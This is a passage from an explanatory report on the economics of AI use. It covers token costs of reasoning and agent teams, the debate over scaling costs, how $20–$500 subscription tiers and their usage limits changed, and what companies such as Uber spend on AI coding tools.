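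A cheaper approach is to start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only if the result fails a check. Compared with always using the highest effort, this cut the median cost, including retries, by 15.5% on the corrected version of SWE-Bench Pro and 41.5% on science questions. It also solved at least as many tasks for every model. The comparison slightly favors the retry method, though, because it allowed two attempts instead of one. The method also needs a reliable way to tell that the first answer is wrong, which is easy for code with good tests but hard for a legal memo.

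### Teams of agents

Several agents working together can use even more tokens because they read each other's messages. If every agent reads a message from every other agent, a round of discussion involves 20 readings for five agents and 870 for thirty.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tests 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, debating difficult multiple-choice questions. They got 57.9% right, compared with 55.5% for a single copy. When the copies revised their own answers without reading the others', they got 58.7% right with less than a tenth of the input. The copies tended to agree with each other, so all 30 contributed about as much as 1.1 independent agents. A stronger model, or agents with different information, might benefit more from debate.

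Dividing a job among specialized agents can improve accuracy. *SensingAgents* (2026) describes a team of agents that identifies a person's activity from motion sensors. The team used about 62,000 tokens per example and was right 79.5% of the time, while a single agent used 15,000 and was right 50.5% of the time. The team therefore used about 78,000 tokens per correct answer, compared with 30,000 for the single agent, but few people would want a system that is wrong half the time, as the single agent was.

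The main benefit of other agent teams is speed. In *RoboTeam* (2026), which tests AI control of groups of robot arms, a single agent and three kinds of agent team completed similar numbers of tasks. For the largest groups of robots, however, the median task took the single agent 22 hours and a team with a hierarchy 5.5 hours. The hierarchical team used 1.9 times as many tokens as the team that used the fewest, but was only 1.3 times as fast on a typical task, so customers can pay a lot more for a modest gain in speed.

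A team of agents doesn't always use more tokens than a single agent. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as team runs. But the single agents had a larger share of the tasks that use the most tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how the two would compare on the same work.

### When a more expensive model costs less

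A model with higher token prices can be cheaper if it needs fewer tokens or fails less often. If someone checks every attempt and the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, the average cost is

cost per finished task = (tokens per attempt + checking per attempt) / success rate

where both costs are in dollars. Suppose a cheap model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, while a better one costs $2.50 and succeeds 80% of the time. With free checking, a finished task costs $3.33 on the cheap model and $3.13 on the better one. If an employee spends $10 worth of time checking each attempt, the costs become $36.67 and $15.63. A small advantage in tokens turns into a large one once people have to look at the failures.

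The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which makes weak models look better than they are. Bai and colleagues' study included problems that all eight models failed, which shows that some jobs won't get done no matter how often a buyer retries them.

A model with a higher listed price can also cost less to run just because it uses fewer tokens. Over nine sets of tasks, Chen and colleagues spent $768 on Claude Opus 4.6 and $1,169 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the listed price of Opus was about twice as high. The higher rate of such reversals mentioned earlier, about one in three, comes from a revised version of the study that added agent tasks, according to its abstract. The revision also changed some of the models, so the agent tasks may not explain the whole increase.

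The choice of model also depends on how much an uncaught mistake costs. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigns a dollar cost to each wrong answer on difficult mathematics questions. Reasoning models were the better choice once a mistake cost more than $0.20. When waiting for an answer also cost up to $5 a minute, a mistake generally had to cost more than $10 before reasoning models were worth using.

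The time a user spends waiting can cost more than the tokens. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, and found in one comparison that waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost of running GPT-5.6 Terra at every setting. This estimate is probably too high for agents, because people can do something else while an agent works, but it may be about right for someone who sits and watches.

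### Does better AI have to cost more to run?

The argument about running costs mentioned earlier comes from Toby Ord's October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*. Ord distinguishes two effects of reinforcement learning. It helps a model reason better with the same number of tokens, and it lets the model make good use of many more tokens. In one early example, the second effect was larger, and the model reasoned for about 30 times as long.

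Ord compared two charts that OpenAI had published with its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much computation to answer each question raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in computation for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculated that, at that rate, training computation would need to grow 10,000-fold to match the improvement from using 100 times as much computation per answer.

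Companies could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. Ord thought this period was nearly over and that most further gains would have to come from longer reasoning. The academic version, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, concludes that the cost of using the models would have to rise by orders of magnitude.

Jean-Stanislas Denain wrote the reply for Epoch AI in February 2026. Denain pointed out that the falling prices described earlier would make the burden temporary, and that models can also learn to reason more briefly, as Claude did between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

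Denain also doubted the 10,000-fold figure. It relies on slopes drawn from a few points on charts with unnumbered horizontal axes, and a better training method can change the slope. In one smaller experiment, a newer method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. But Denain acknowledged that prices might fall more slowly in future, because very small models may never be capable agents.

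Ord and Denain are partly describing different customers. Ord's argument is about people who want the newest abilities, and Denain's is about people who can wait. The cost trends covered earlier support both arguments, because testing the best models has become more expensive while matching an old score has become cheaper.

It is harder to tell whether agents are getting more expensive relative to the work they do. If an agent can do jobs three times as long and each job costs three times as much, the cost per hour of work is unchanged. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, tried to answer this with data from METR, an organization that tests AI agents. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes in 50% of attempts. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly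 cost.

At their cheapest, the agents cost from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for OpenAI's o3. Costs rose steeply on tasks near the limit of each agent's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The higher figure is about what the human engineers in METR's data cost. Models that could complete longer tasks tended to cost more per hour, which Ord called "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising.

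The evidence looks weaker than that. Ord notes that it covers only a few models and that METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer ones from an older, expensive model. The method also tends to overstate costs, because METR's chart shows the spending limit for each task rather than the average amount spent. For example, if a model needs a $20 limit to reach a horizon of 1.5 hours, because some four-hour tasks require that much, Ord's method would give about $13 an hour, even if a typical 1.5-hour task costs $2.

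In more recent measurements, the cost of using AI for ordinary coding tasks was far below human wages. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.24 per task at extra-high effort, which would buy just over two minutes of work at the average US wage. But the model could also solve these tasks at low effort, so this figure doesn't show the cost of work at the limit of its ability.

Because agents reread their records, hourly costs may rise with the length of a job. If a job twice as long takes twice as many steps, doubling the 50-step session to 100 steps raises the cost per step by 70% without caching. With caching, the total rises from $2.85 to $6.52, and the cost per step rises by only about 15%. If every doubling added 15%, a job 16 times as long would cost about three-quarters more per step, but the increase would get steeper as rereading made up more of the bill.

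Ord's forecast is also too recent to judge. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, a comment that appears to be Ord's puts the noticeable slowdown in 2027 or later.

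## How subscriptions went from $20 to $200 a month

Most individuals pay a monthly fee for AI rather than a price per token, and the fees have hardly changed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus at $20 in 2023, and OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?* still gives that price. Subscriptions reached $200 because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added more expensive plans alongside the old ones. Since then, the companies have repeatedly changed how much work the $200 plans allow, usually without changing the price.

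### The plans and their prices

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Plus as a pilot in February 2023. According to *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (OpenAI, 2023), subscribers paid $20 a month for access at busy times, faster responses and early use of new features. ChatGPT was also available for free, so subscribers were mostly paying to avoid waiting.

ChatGPT Pro followed in December 2024 at ten times the price. It included unlimited use of o1, OpenAI's best model at the time, and a mode in which o1 reasoned for longer before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* attributed the price to the extra computing this took and said the plan was meant for researchers and engineers. Anthropic's Max plan came out in April 2025 with two levels: $100 a month for five times the use of its $20 Pro plan, and $200 for twenty times. In a statement quoted in PPC Land's *Anthropic launches new Max plan for Claude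 AI*, Anthropic said more access was the top request from its most active users.

The three companies' prices then converged. In April 2026 OpenAI added a $100 plan, which MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds New $100/Month ChatGPT Subscription Tier for Heavier Codex Use* (2026) noted gave it pricing similar to Anthropic's. A month later Google (2026) added its own $100 plan and cut its top plan from $250 to $200. These are the main individual plans in late 2026, at US prices:

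| Monthly price | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | – | – | AI Plus |
| $20 | Plus | Pro | AI Pro |
| $100 | Pro 100 | Max | AI Ultra (5x) |
| $200 | Pro 200 | Ultra | AI Ultra (20x) |
| $500 | Pro 500 | – | – |

The $500 plan dates from September 2026. It offers a larger allowance and a very fast mode, Ultrafast, which uses up the allowance eight times as quickly as normal speed.

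Anthropic renamed its $200 plan from Max 20x to Ultra on October 30, 2026. It also dropped the plan's five-hour usage limit for verified accounts but kept the price and the weekly limit, as EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reports. 林 (2026) explains in the Taiwanese news article *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* that Anthropic verifies accounts automatically from their history and payment records to prevent fraud. Verified subscribers can now run agents all day without a forced pause, but they can also use up their weekly allowance early in the week.

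### What people thought of $200

Reviewers thought $200 a month was expensive. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s new Pro subscription will cost you $200 per month* called it "exorbitant". When Anthropic matched the price four months later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription* (2025) described the company as the latest to test the limits of what it could charge consumers. The technology news site VentureBeat wrote that few professionals would have considered the expense justifiable a year earlier, but that the plan could still make sense for people who bill clients $150 an hour or more. For them, $200 is at most 80 minutes of work. These are journalists' impressions, and nobody seems to have surveyed users at the time about what they would pay.

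Other people expected much higher prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches $200 'Max Plan' for power users* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI appeared to be considering specialized agents, at up to $20,000 a month, to do the work of highly paid professionals. It also noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said even the $200 plan wasn't profitable. OpenAI's most expensive individual plan now costs $500, so $20,000 was far too high as a forecast of subscription prices. Metered use has reached such sums, though. One Microsoft employee reported $28,000 of it in 28 days.

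#### Who expected heavy use to spread?

OpenAI said it expected ChatGPT Pro's audience to be "power users", according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Announces $200 Monthly Subscription for ChatGPT Pro* (2024), and VentureBeat called such users a small but growing group. Both were describing a minority, but neither predicted that heavy use would remain a niche, so their remarks don't show that everyone in 2024 thought it would.

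Clearer statements came later. In LeadDev's *Your AI-coding budget just got a lot more complicated* (2026), the software engineering professor Sebastian Baltes said people had assumed that tools would get more efficient and token use would become less of a problem. The developer Trisha Gee said vendors hadn't expected developers to start thousands of long-running agents. Both were describing other people's beliefs after events had proved them wrong, so hindsight may have exaggerated the difference between what was expected and what happened.

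In 2025, VentureBeat suggested that the industry might move from flat subscriptions towards charging for usage, because each AI request costs money to serve, while an extra user of ordinary software adds little cost. The Decoder expected the same change. Within about a year, several companies had made it for at least some of their customers.

#### How many people pay $200

Subscriber counts by plan are scarce. The closest substitute is a report, repeated by VentureBeat, that OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by $300 million within two months of Pro's launch. If all of that came from new $200 subscriptions, Pro would have gained 125,000 subscribers. The real number was probably lower, since OpenAI's other sales were surely growing too.

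Agents have spread far beyond that group. Codex passed three million weekly users in April 2026, five times as many as three months earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan targets Claude Max* (2026). OpenAI told Constantin (2026), in *‘A new renaissance of creativity’*, that by late September more than 35 million people a week were building things with Codex or ChatGPT Work, its counterpart for office tasks. The second figure includes an extra product, so the two aren't directly comparable, and many of these people will be on cheaper plans.

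Low-cost plans have grown as well. *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (OpenAI, 2026) says that Go, which OpenAI first sold in India, was its fastest-growing plan in January 2026. *Google's most affordable AI plan just got much more tempting* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google cut AI Plus from $8 to $5 in June and doubled its storage. A minority of individual users now pays much more than anyone paid in 2023, while many new subscribers pay less than $20.

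#### What heavy users say now

People who pay $200 a month complain mostly about how much use they get. In June 2025, a developer posting in *I don't really get ULTRA Plan*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, was willing to pay $200 to any company that would cover a full working day of ten hours or more. In December 2026, *Google AI Ultra users cry foul over 40% cut to usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) quoted someone who had cancelled two $200 accounts at OpenAI and bought one from Google, then found that Google had cut its limits too. Another Google subscriber, in the forum thread *Ultra Plan = Free Plan*, thought the $200 would be better spent on metered access to Anthropic's models.

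These anecdotes come from a biased sample, since people who still find $200 absurd have no reason to complain about quotas on a subscribers' forum. The posts show that some people now treat $200 as an ordinary working expense, but not how many do, or whether the same people would have refused to pay it in 2023.

### How the allowances changed

Anthropic first described the Max plan's limits in messages, a measure that suited chatbots better than agents. Subscribers could send at least 225 messages in each five-hour session on the $100 plan and 900 on the $200 plan, according to TestingCatalog's *Claude Max subscription offers high usage and priority features* (2025). Anthropic could restrict anyone who used more than 50 sessions a month.

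Weekly limits followed on August 28, 2025. In an email to subscribers, reproduced in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, Anthropic blamed people who shared or resold accounts and people who ran Claude around the clock in the background. One subscriber had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of Claude on a $200 plan, according to Neowin's *Claude Code gets throttled as Anthropic rolls out fresh usage caps* (2025). Anthropic estimated that the new limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. Most people on the $100 plan could expect 140 to 280 hours of Sonnet 4 a week, though only someone running agents in parallel could use more than the 168 hours in a week.

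#### From 20x to 10x

Anthropic also narrowed what it promised for its $200 plan. An early version of *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* offered "20x more usage than Pro". A later version offered twenty times more "per session", meaning each five-hour window. The plan is now called Ultra, and the current plan table gives it ten times Pro's weekly allowance. Anthropic didn't change the weekly limit when it renamed the plan, so subscribers presumably already got only ten times Pro's weekly use when the name still included "20x".

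The weekly allowances now rise in proportion to the price: one unit for $20, five for $100 and ten for $200. Heavy users of Claude therefore get no bulk discount, but they do get other benefits, including monthly API credits. Max and Ultra subscribers can also spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable, while Pro subscribers have to pay for it with metered credits, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*.

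For a few hours in April 2026, it looked as if Anthropic might remove its coding agent, Claude Code, from the $20 Pro plan. Willison (2026) reported in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* that the company's price list showed Claude Code only on the Max plans. Anthropic had not announced the change and soon reversed it, and Pro still includes Claude Code.

#### OpenAI's cancelled cut

In spring 2026, OpenAI's $200 plan offered a bulk discount, with twice as much Codex use per dollar as the $100 plan. OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed the $100 plan at five times the Codex use of Plus and the $200 plan at twenty times. In September, on the day it launched the $500 plan, OpenAI announced that it would halve the Codex and Work use included in the $200 plan from the end of October, without changing the price.

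After subscribers objected, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux announced on October 29 that the company would drop the cut and double the limits on all its Pro plans (McNeal, 2026, *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*). According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, limits doubled for Pro 100 and Pro 500 subscribers, but existing Pro 200 subscribers kept the allowance they already had. Pro 200 subscribers on the new, lower allowance had it doubled, which brought them up to the old level.

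If the spring multiples still held, the $100 and $200 plans now give the same amount of Codex per dollar. The planned cut to the $200 plan would have had the same effect, but OpenAI instead raised the $100 plan's Codex allowance, which costs it more.

Less than a month later, OpenAI told Codex users by email that it had been deducting too little from their usage limits for some requests to its newest models. After the correction, subscribers reached their limits sooner for the same price. Gupta (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box* that the email gave no figures. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its Pro allowances either, so subscribers can't tell how much of October's increase remained.

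OpenAI and Anthropic both offer freedom from short-term limits as a benefit of their expensive plans. In August 2026, OpenAI brought back five-hour limits on Codex and Work for Plus subscribers, but not for Pro subscribers, to help manage its computing capacity, according to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026). OpenAI has since promised not to bring them back on Pro 200. A five-hour limit hardly matters to someone who asks a few questions a day, but it can stop an agent halfway through a job.

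#### Google's "compute-used" limits

In May 2026 Google stopped counting prompts per day in its Gemini app and began measuring how much computing each request used. Its limits now refresh every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly cap. Google argued, reasonably, that a simple text question uses far less computing than a video or a complex coding job. PhoneArena's *Google just shook up its AI plans* warned that the measure was vague enough for allowances to shrink quietly while the price stayed the same.

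That seems to have happened in December. One subscriber who tracked usage before and after the monthly reset found that the weekly allowance on the $200 plan had fallen by roughly 40%, from about 2,200 "API-equivalent units" to nearly 1,300. This is one person's measurement, but other users complained of a similar drop. McNeal thought Google appeared to have made the cut without announcing it. Google had also removed two older models, leaving subscribers with ones that use more tokens.

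Google had also gone back on its promise of "No weekly rate limit" for $200 plan subscribers using Antigravity, its platform for coding with agents. A subscriber in the forum thread *[Ultra] Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?* reported that the plan's description had changed to "Highest weekly rate limits" after users noticed waits of several days.

#### Temporary increases

Allowances have also gone up, often temporarily. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* raised weekly limits by 50% from May 13 to August 31, 2026. When a 50% increase ends, subscribers lose a third of the allowance they have got used to, even though the limit has only returned to normal.

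Such changes make individual complaints hard to interpret. In *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* (2026), a user building a small office tool said that from mid-March onwards they reached the weekly limit after three or four days, with the same habits as before. The user had no way to tell whether OpenAI had lowered the limit, the project had grown so that the agent had more text to reread at every step, or a newer model was using more tokens for the same work.

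### What $200 buys at list prices

One way to compare allowances is by what the same tokens would have cost through the API. That cost depends heavily on whether the subscriber chats or runs agents.

In December 2024, ChatGPT Pro had no fixed allowance from which to calculate the value of a subscription. OpenAI's list price for o1 was $15 per million input tokens. If output cost $60 per million, and a question took 1,000 tokens to ask and 5,000 to answer, including reasoning, each question would have cost about 32 cents. A subscriber would have had to ask about 21 questions a day to use $200 worth of tokens in a month. A researcher might have asked that many, but most people would not have.

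Anthropic's original $200 plan allowed about 45,000 short messages a month (900 in each of 50 sessions). A message to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 1,000 tokens of input and 500 of output would have cost about a cent at list price, and the full allowance about $470. A subscriber would have had to send three messages a minute for 250 hours to use it all. A more likely 100 messages a day would have cost about $32 a month.

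Agents changed this completely, as the following estimates show.

| Date | Plans costing $200 in total | Value at list prices | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Claude Max 20x | Up to $470 | Full allowance of short messages |
| Summer 2025 | Claude Max 20x | Tens of thousands of dollars | One extreme user, before weekly limits |
| 2025 | Cursor Ultra | $400 plus a bonus | Reply on Cursor's forum |
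| May 2026 | A $100 Claude plan and a $100 ChatGPT plan | $2,180 | Willison's estimated use in a month |
| November 2026 | Google AI Ultra | $9,500, if a unit is a dollar | One user's measurements |
| December 2026 | Google AI Ultra | $5,600, if a unit is a dollar | The same user's measurements |

The Cursor figure comes from the thread *Clarification on ultra limit*. It is probably low because Cursor relies heavily on models it has to buy from other companies. The Google figures are the least reliable. They are weekly allowances multiplied by 4.33 to get a month, and they depend on an "API-equivalent unit" meaning a dollar at list prices, which McNeal doesn't confirm.

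The table can't show a trend because it mixes sellers, types of user and kinds of evidence. Some rows describe an allowance and others what a person used. Willison may not have reached either plan's limit, in which case $200 could have bought more than $2,180 worth of tokens. The list-price value of the same work also depends on the mix of cached and fresh tokens. The safest conclusion is that a committed user of agents in 2026 could get tokens worth around ten times the fee, while someone who mainly chatted in early 2025 would have struggled to use even the fee's worth.

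The tokens also do more than they used to. At Fable 5.2's prices with caching, Willison's $2,180 would pay for about 765 of the 50-step agent sessions described earlier, compared with 21 at GPT-4's prices.

By the same arithmetic, anyone who runs fewer than about 70 of these sessions a month, or a little over two a day, would pay less than $200 with metered billing at API prices. Anthropic has made that choice less clear by adding API credits to its subscriptions, $100 a month with Max and $200 with Ultra. A subscriber who claims and uses all the credits gets the whole fee back in metered tokens, on top of the usage the plan includes.

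### From allowances to meters

Cursor was one of the first AI coding companies to tie an ordinary subscription to token prices. In June 2025 it changed its Pro plan from a limit of 500 requests a month to at least $20 of model use at API prices. In the company's announcement, Truell presented the change as more generous and let existing customers keep the old method. Someone explaining the change in a reply to the thread *I don't really get ULTRA Plan* expected most users to get at least as many requests as before. The exceptions would be people who worked in several tabs at once or ran agents in the background, and Cursor's new $200 plan was meant for them.

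A request limit counts a one-line question and an hour of agent work the same, which makes it a bad deal for the seller once agents become common. A dollar limit passes the extra cost of agent work on to the customer. That is fairer to light users, but customers then need to know what a request will cost before they send it, which is hard with agents.

GitHub faced the same problem in 2026. According to LeadDev, internal documentation suggested that the cost of serving Copilot customers had nearly doubled between January and late April. GitHub moved towards billing in "AI Credits" based on tokens, with multipliers that make more capable models and long agent sessions use credits faster. In the same article, Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia, a professor at the Central European University, defended the vendors, arguing that a coding tool in April 2026 was a very different product from the one sold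 under the same name in January. That is a fair point about costs, but customers who had budgeted for a flat fee still had to pay the difference.

Anthropic planned a similar separation between use by people and use by programs, apparently because it was willing to subsidize a person typing but not scripts that could run all night. In May 2026, Claude Marketplaces' *This week in Claude* reported that from June 15 the company would charge automated use of Claude to a separate pool of $20 to $200 a month, depending on the plan. Some heavy users would have got as little as a twentieth of the automated use they had before.

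Since December 2026, ChatGPT subscribers have had a single allowance for ChatGPT, Work and Codex, which OpenAI measures in tokens (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*). Before that, ordinary chat had its own limits, so someone who used up the Codex allowance could still discuss their project with ChatGPT's reasoning models. Quick replies from the Instant model don't count towards the shared allowance. OpenAI expects most users to hit their limits less often, but hasn't disclosed the size of the allowance. *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, a TechRadar opinion column, predicted that many paying customers would resent the trade-off.

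#### What users object to

Users often object more to unclear metering than to metering itself. A post in *Paying for ChatGPT Plus Just to Be Locked Out* (2026) complained that Codex charged in tokens but displayed its limits in hours, with no published way to convert between them. The post also noted that large codebases and long sessions use more of the limit per message, and that system files count against it before the agent has written any code.

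Another suspicion is that companies tighten cheap plans to sell expensive ones. When OpenAI introduced the $100 plan in April 2026, it also changed Codex limits on Plus to favor steady use through the week over long single-day sessions. Notebookcheck (2026) reported that some skeptical Reddit users thought the change made the more expensive plans look better. OpenAI called the new plan a "more accessible" option for heavier daily use, and a spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI has a new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan* claimed that Codex gave more coding capacity per dollar than Claude Code. The users and OpenAI could both be right, but the capacity claim is hard to check because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how many tokens its plans include.

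#### Business plans

Business customers have moved further towards metered pricing than individuals have. Anthropic now calls its Enterprise seats with included usage "legacy" seats. Its summer promotion raised the weekly Claude Code allowance for those seats but not for the newer metered seats, which had no weekly allowance.

OpenAI's business customers also pay for Codex by the token. OpenAI's *Manage usage limits and overages in ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu* describes how an employer's administrator can set a monthly limit on each employee's use, with exceptions for particular groups or people. The limit is in credits or dollars, depending on the contract.

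## What companies spend on AI, and what they get for it

The typical company spends less than $20 a month per employee on AI. A small group, largely startups backed by venture capital, spends about $10,000. The best research on whether heavy spending pays off comes from software development, where the evidence is much stronger for spending hundreds of dollars a month per engineer than for spending many thousands.

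### What payment records show

Ramp handles corporate cards and bills, so it can see what its customers pay. Its economists publish the Ramp AI Index, which covered more than 70,000 US businesses when Ramp began reporting spending per employee in mid-2026, according to Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* They ranked firms by monthly AI spending per employee and called the top 1% "AI-pilled". The median firm in that group spent $7,449 per employee, the source of the widely quoted $7,500 figure. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the median had risen to about $10,200 by October.

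| Firms, by AI spending per employee | First figures, mid-2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | $7,449 | $10,200 |
| Top 10% | $611 | $801 |
| Median firm | $11.38 | $16.32 |

The median firm's spending grew slightly faster in percentage terms than the top group's, but the increase was about $5 a month, compared with more than $2,700 for the top group.

Ramp's customers are not typical American businesses. Ramp says they lean towards startups and technology firms. In July, 56% of them paid for AI, whereas 22% of firms in a Census Bureau survey said they used it, according to TechInformed. The two measures differ in method, but the gap also fits Ramp's customer mix. Among firms paying for AI, those backed by venture capital spent a median of $76 per employee, compared with $7 for those owned by private equity.

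Spending per employee also doesn't measure how much employees use AI. Ramp counts payments for API tokens and AI infrastructure, some of which may run the products a firm sells. A startup with five employees and a popular app could spend $50,000 a month on AI that answers its customers' questions. At $10,000 per employee, it would be in the top 1% even if none of the five used a coding agent. The data can also understate employees' use. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that they miss free AI tools and AI features built into other software. Ramp also sells a product for managing token spending, so it benefits when companies worry about these costs.

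Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, though this figure comes from Ramp's customers and may not hold for the whole market. In October, engineering teams made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service and support made up 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, possibly because companies were setting up chatbots.

Ramp compared the top group's $7,449 with an engineer's salary and concluded that AI spending was still less than half the salary. But the $7,449 is an average over all employees, while engineers are a highly paid group. Suppose engineers make up half of a firm's staff and account for 72% of its AI spending. At October's $10,200 per employee, the firm would spend about $14,700 per engineer, close to what many engineers cost. Some of the heaviest spenders may therefore be closer to matching engineers'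 salaries than Ramp's comparison suggests, although part of that money could be going toward running products.

#### Are agents working through the weekend?

If companies had agents running around the clock, Sunday should account for about a seventh of their token use, or 14%. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026), Kharazian and Stevens found that Sunday's share fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as its 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions. They conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI work during office hours.

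The share could have fallen without any drop in autonomous use if weekday use by staff grew faster. Agents that answer customers may also get little use on Sundays if those customers are other businesses. Still, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the claim in SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) that a few hundred companies running agents day and night produce most of the leading AI companies' revenue.

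### What executives expect to spend

Surveys reach a wider range of firms, but rely on executives knowing what their companies spend. In Atlanta Fed (2026), more than half of firms expected to spend no more than $200 per employee in 2026, or about $17 a month. Ramp's median for October works out to $196 a year. The figures are this close partly by luck, since the samples and definitions differ, but two unrelated methods both suggest that the typical firm spends very little on AI.

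The top tenth of firms in the survey planned to spend at least $2,800 per employee, or $233 a month. That is the group's minimum, so it should be lower than Ramp's $801 a month, which is the middle of its top tenth. Before the Atlanta Fed limited the influence of extreme answers, the mean was $3,108, more than 15 times the $200 that most firms did not expect to exceed. Average AI spending per employee can therefore be far higher than what most companies plan to spend.

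### From leaderboards to caps

Many companies first worried that employees would use AI too little. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee in 2025, and how Coinbase dismissed engineers who didn't adopt the tools. By spring 2026, some technology companies were treating high token use as an achievement in itself, a practice known as tokenmaxxing.

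Amazon had an internal leaderboard that ranked employees by how many tokens they used. Some employees ran throwaway tasks to raise their rank, and Amazon shut the leaderboard down, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). One executive told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Meta reportedly dropped its own ranking.

Token rankings would be a poor measure even if nobody cheated. Agents use far more tokens when they repeat work without making progress, so an engineer who gives vague instructions can outrank one who gets the same result with a short, clear request.

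#### Uber

Uber's case is the best documented. Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, told the news site The Information that AI use had exceeded the company's budget, Orosa reports in *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over*. Claude Code had spread to roughly 5,000 engineers faster than Uber expected, and heavy users were each spending about $2,000 a month. By April, Uber had spent all the money it budgeted for 2026. Accounts differ on whether this was its whole AI budget or only the part for Claude Code.

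Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, a spokesperson told Bloomberg, so someone who uses both Cursor and Claude Code can spend $3,000. News reports often describe the limit simply as $1,500 a month per employee. It covers only agentic coding software, and employees can ask permission to exceed it and can track their spending on a dashboard, according to Bloomberg's *Uber caps staff use of AI coding tools after blowing its budget* (2026).

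Using up a year's budget in four months means spending at three times the planned rate, but the plan may have been too low. If all 5,000 engineers reached the limit on one tool every month, Uber would pay $90 million a year, less than 3% of the $3.4 billion it spent on research and development in 2025. Uber could afford that, but one of its executives said the spending was getting "harder to justify" because higher token use had no clear link to more useful features for customers.

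#### When AI costs more than staff

Executives at a few companies say their companies spend more on AI than on people. *‘AI-pilled’ firms spend $7,500 per employee each month on AI* (2026) cites an Nvidia executive who said that computing cost more than employees' salaries, and the head of the startup Mercor, who said the company spent more on tokens for internal agents than on its staff. Nvidia designs AI chips, so its computing costs might also include training models and running experiments, and the comparison may be a poor guide to what coding tools cost.

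AI developers are unusual customers too. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions OpenAI's "soaring" internal spending on AI coding, but OpenAI produces its own tokens and doesn't have to pay list price for them.

Spending by the heaviest individual users is even less useful for setting a budget. In the Microsoft figures mentioned at the start, the highest monthly cost was more than 90 times the median. One such user can show what is possible with a lot of agents, but that isn't evidence that everyone at a company could or should work that way.

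### What happened to spending after July

In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that spending by the heaviest-spending 1% fell 9.7%, from $7,976 per employee in July to $7,205 in August. Kharazian called this a "crack in the AI thesis", the thesis being that businesses would keep spending more on the best models.

Late transactions then changed the figures considerably. July's median was first reported as about $7,400 in Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, but had risen to $9,873 by the time SaaStr reported the September results. The table compares the first and later figures for the top 1%. The revised amounts for August and September are calculated from the percentage changes Ramp gave a month later.

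| Month in 2026 | First published | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| July | $7,400 | $9,873 |
| August | $7,205 | about $8,570 |
| September | $9,568 | about $9,360 |
| October | $10,200 | – |

In the revised figures, spending fell by about 13% in August, a drop that appears to have been real, but had passed its July level by October. The July figure was revised by about a third, more than any monthly change in the table, so a single month's change in this group deserves little weight.

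Ramp offered several reasons for the August drop. Many engineers take holidays then, and AI spending has also dipped around November and December. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut prices. The cheaper default models mentioned earlier had also helped reduce the share of tokens going to frontier models, from a peak of 53% in August to 45% in early September.

Price cuts seem to have had the more lasting effect. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September, and Kharazian's November update reported a further 21% fall in one month. Total AI spending nevertheless rose by 1.65% in October, to a new peak. If spending on tokens grew at the same rate, token use must have risen by about 29%:

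growth in tokens = 1.0165 / 0.79 ≈ 1.29

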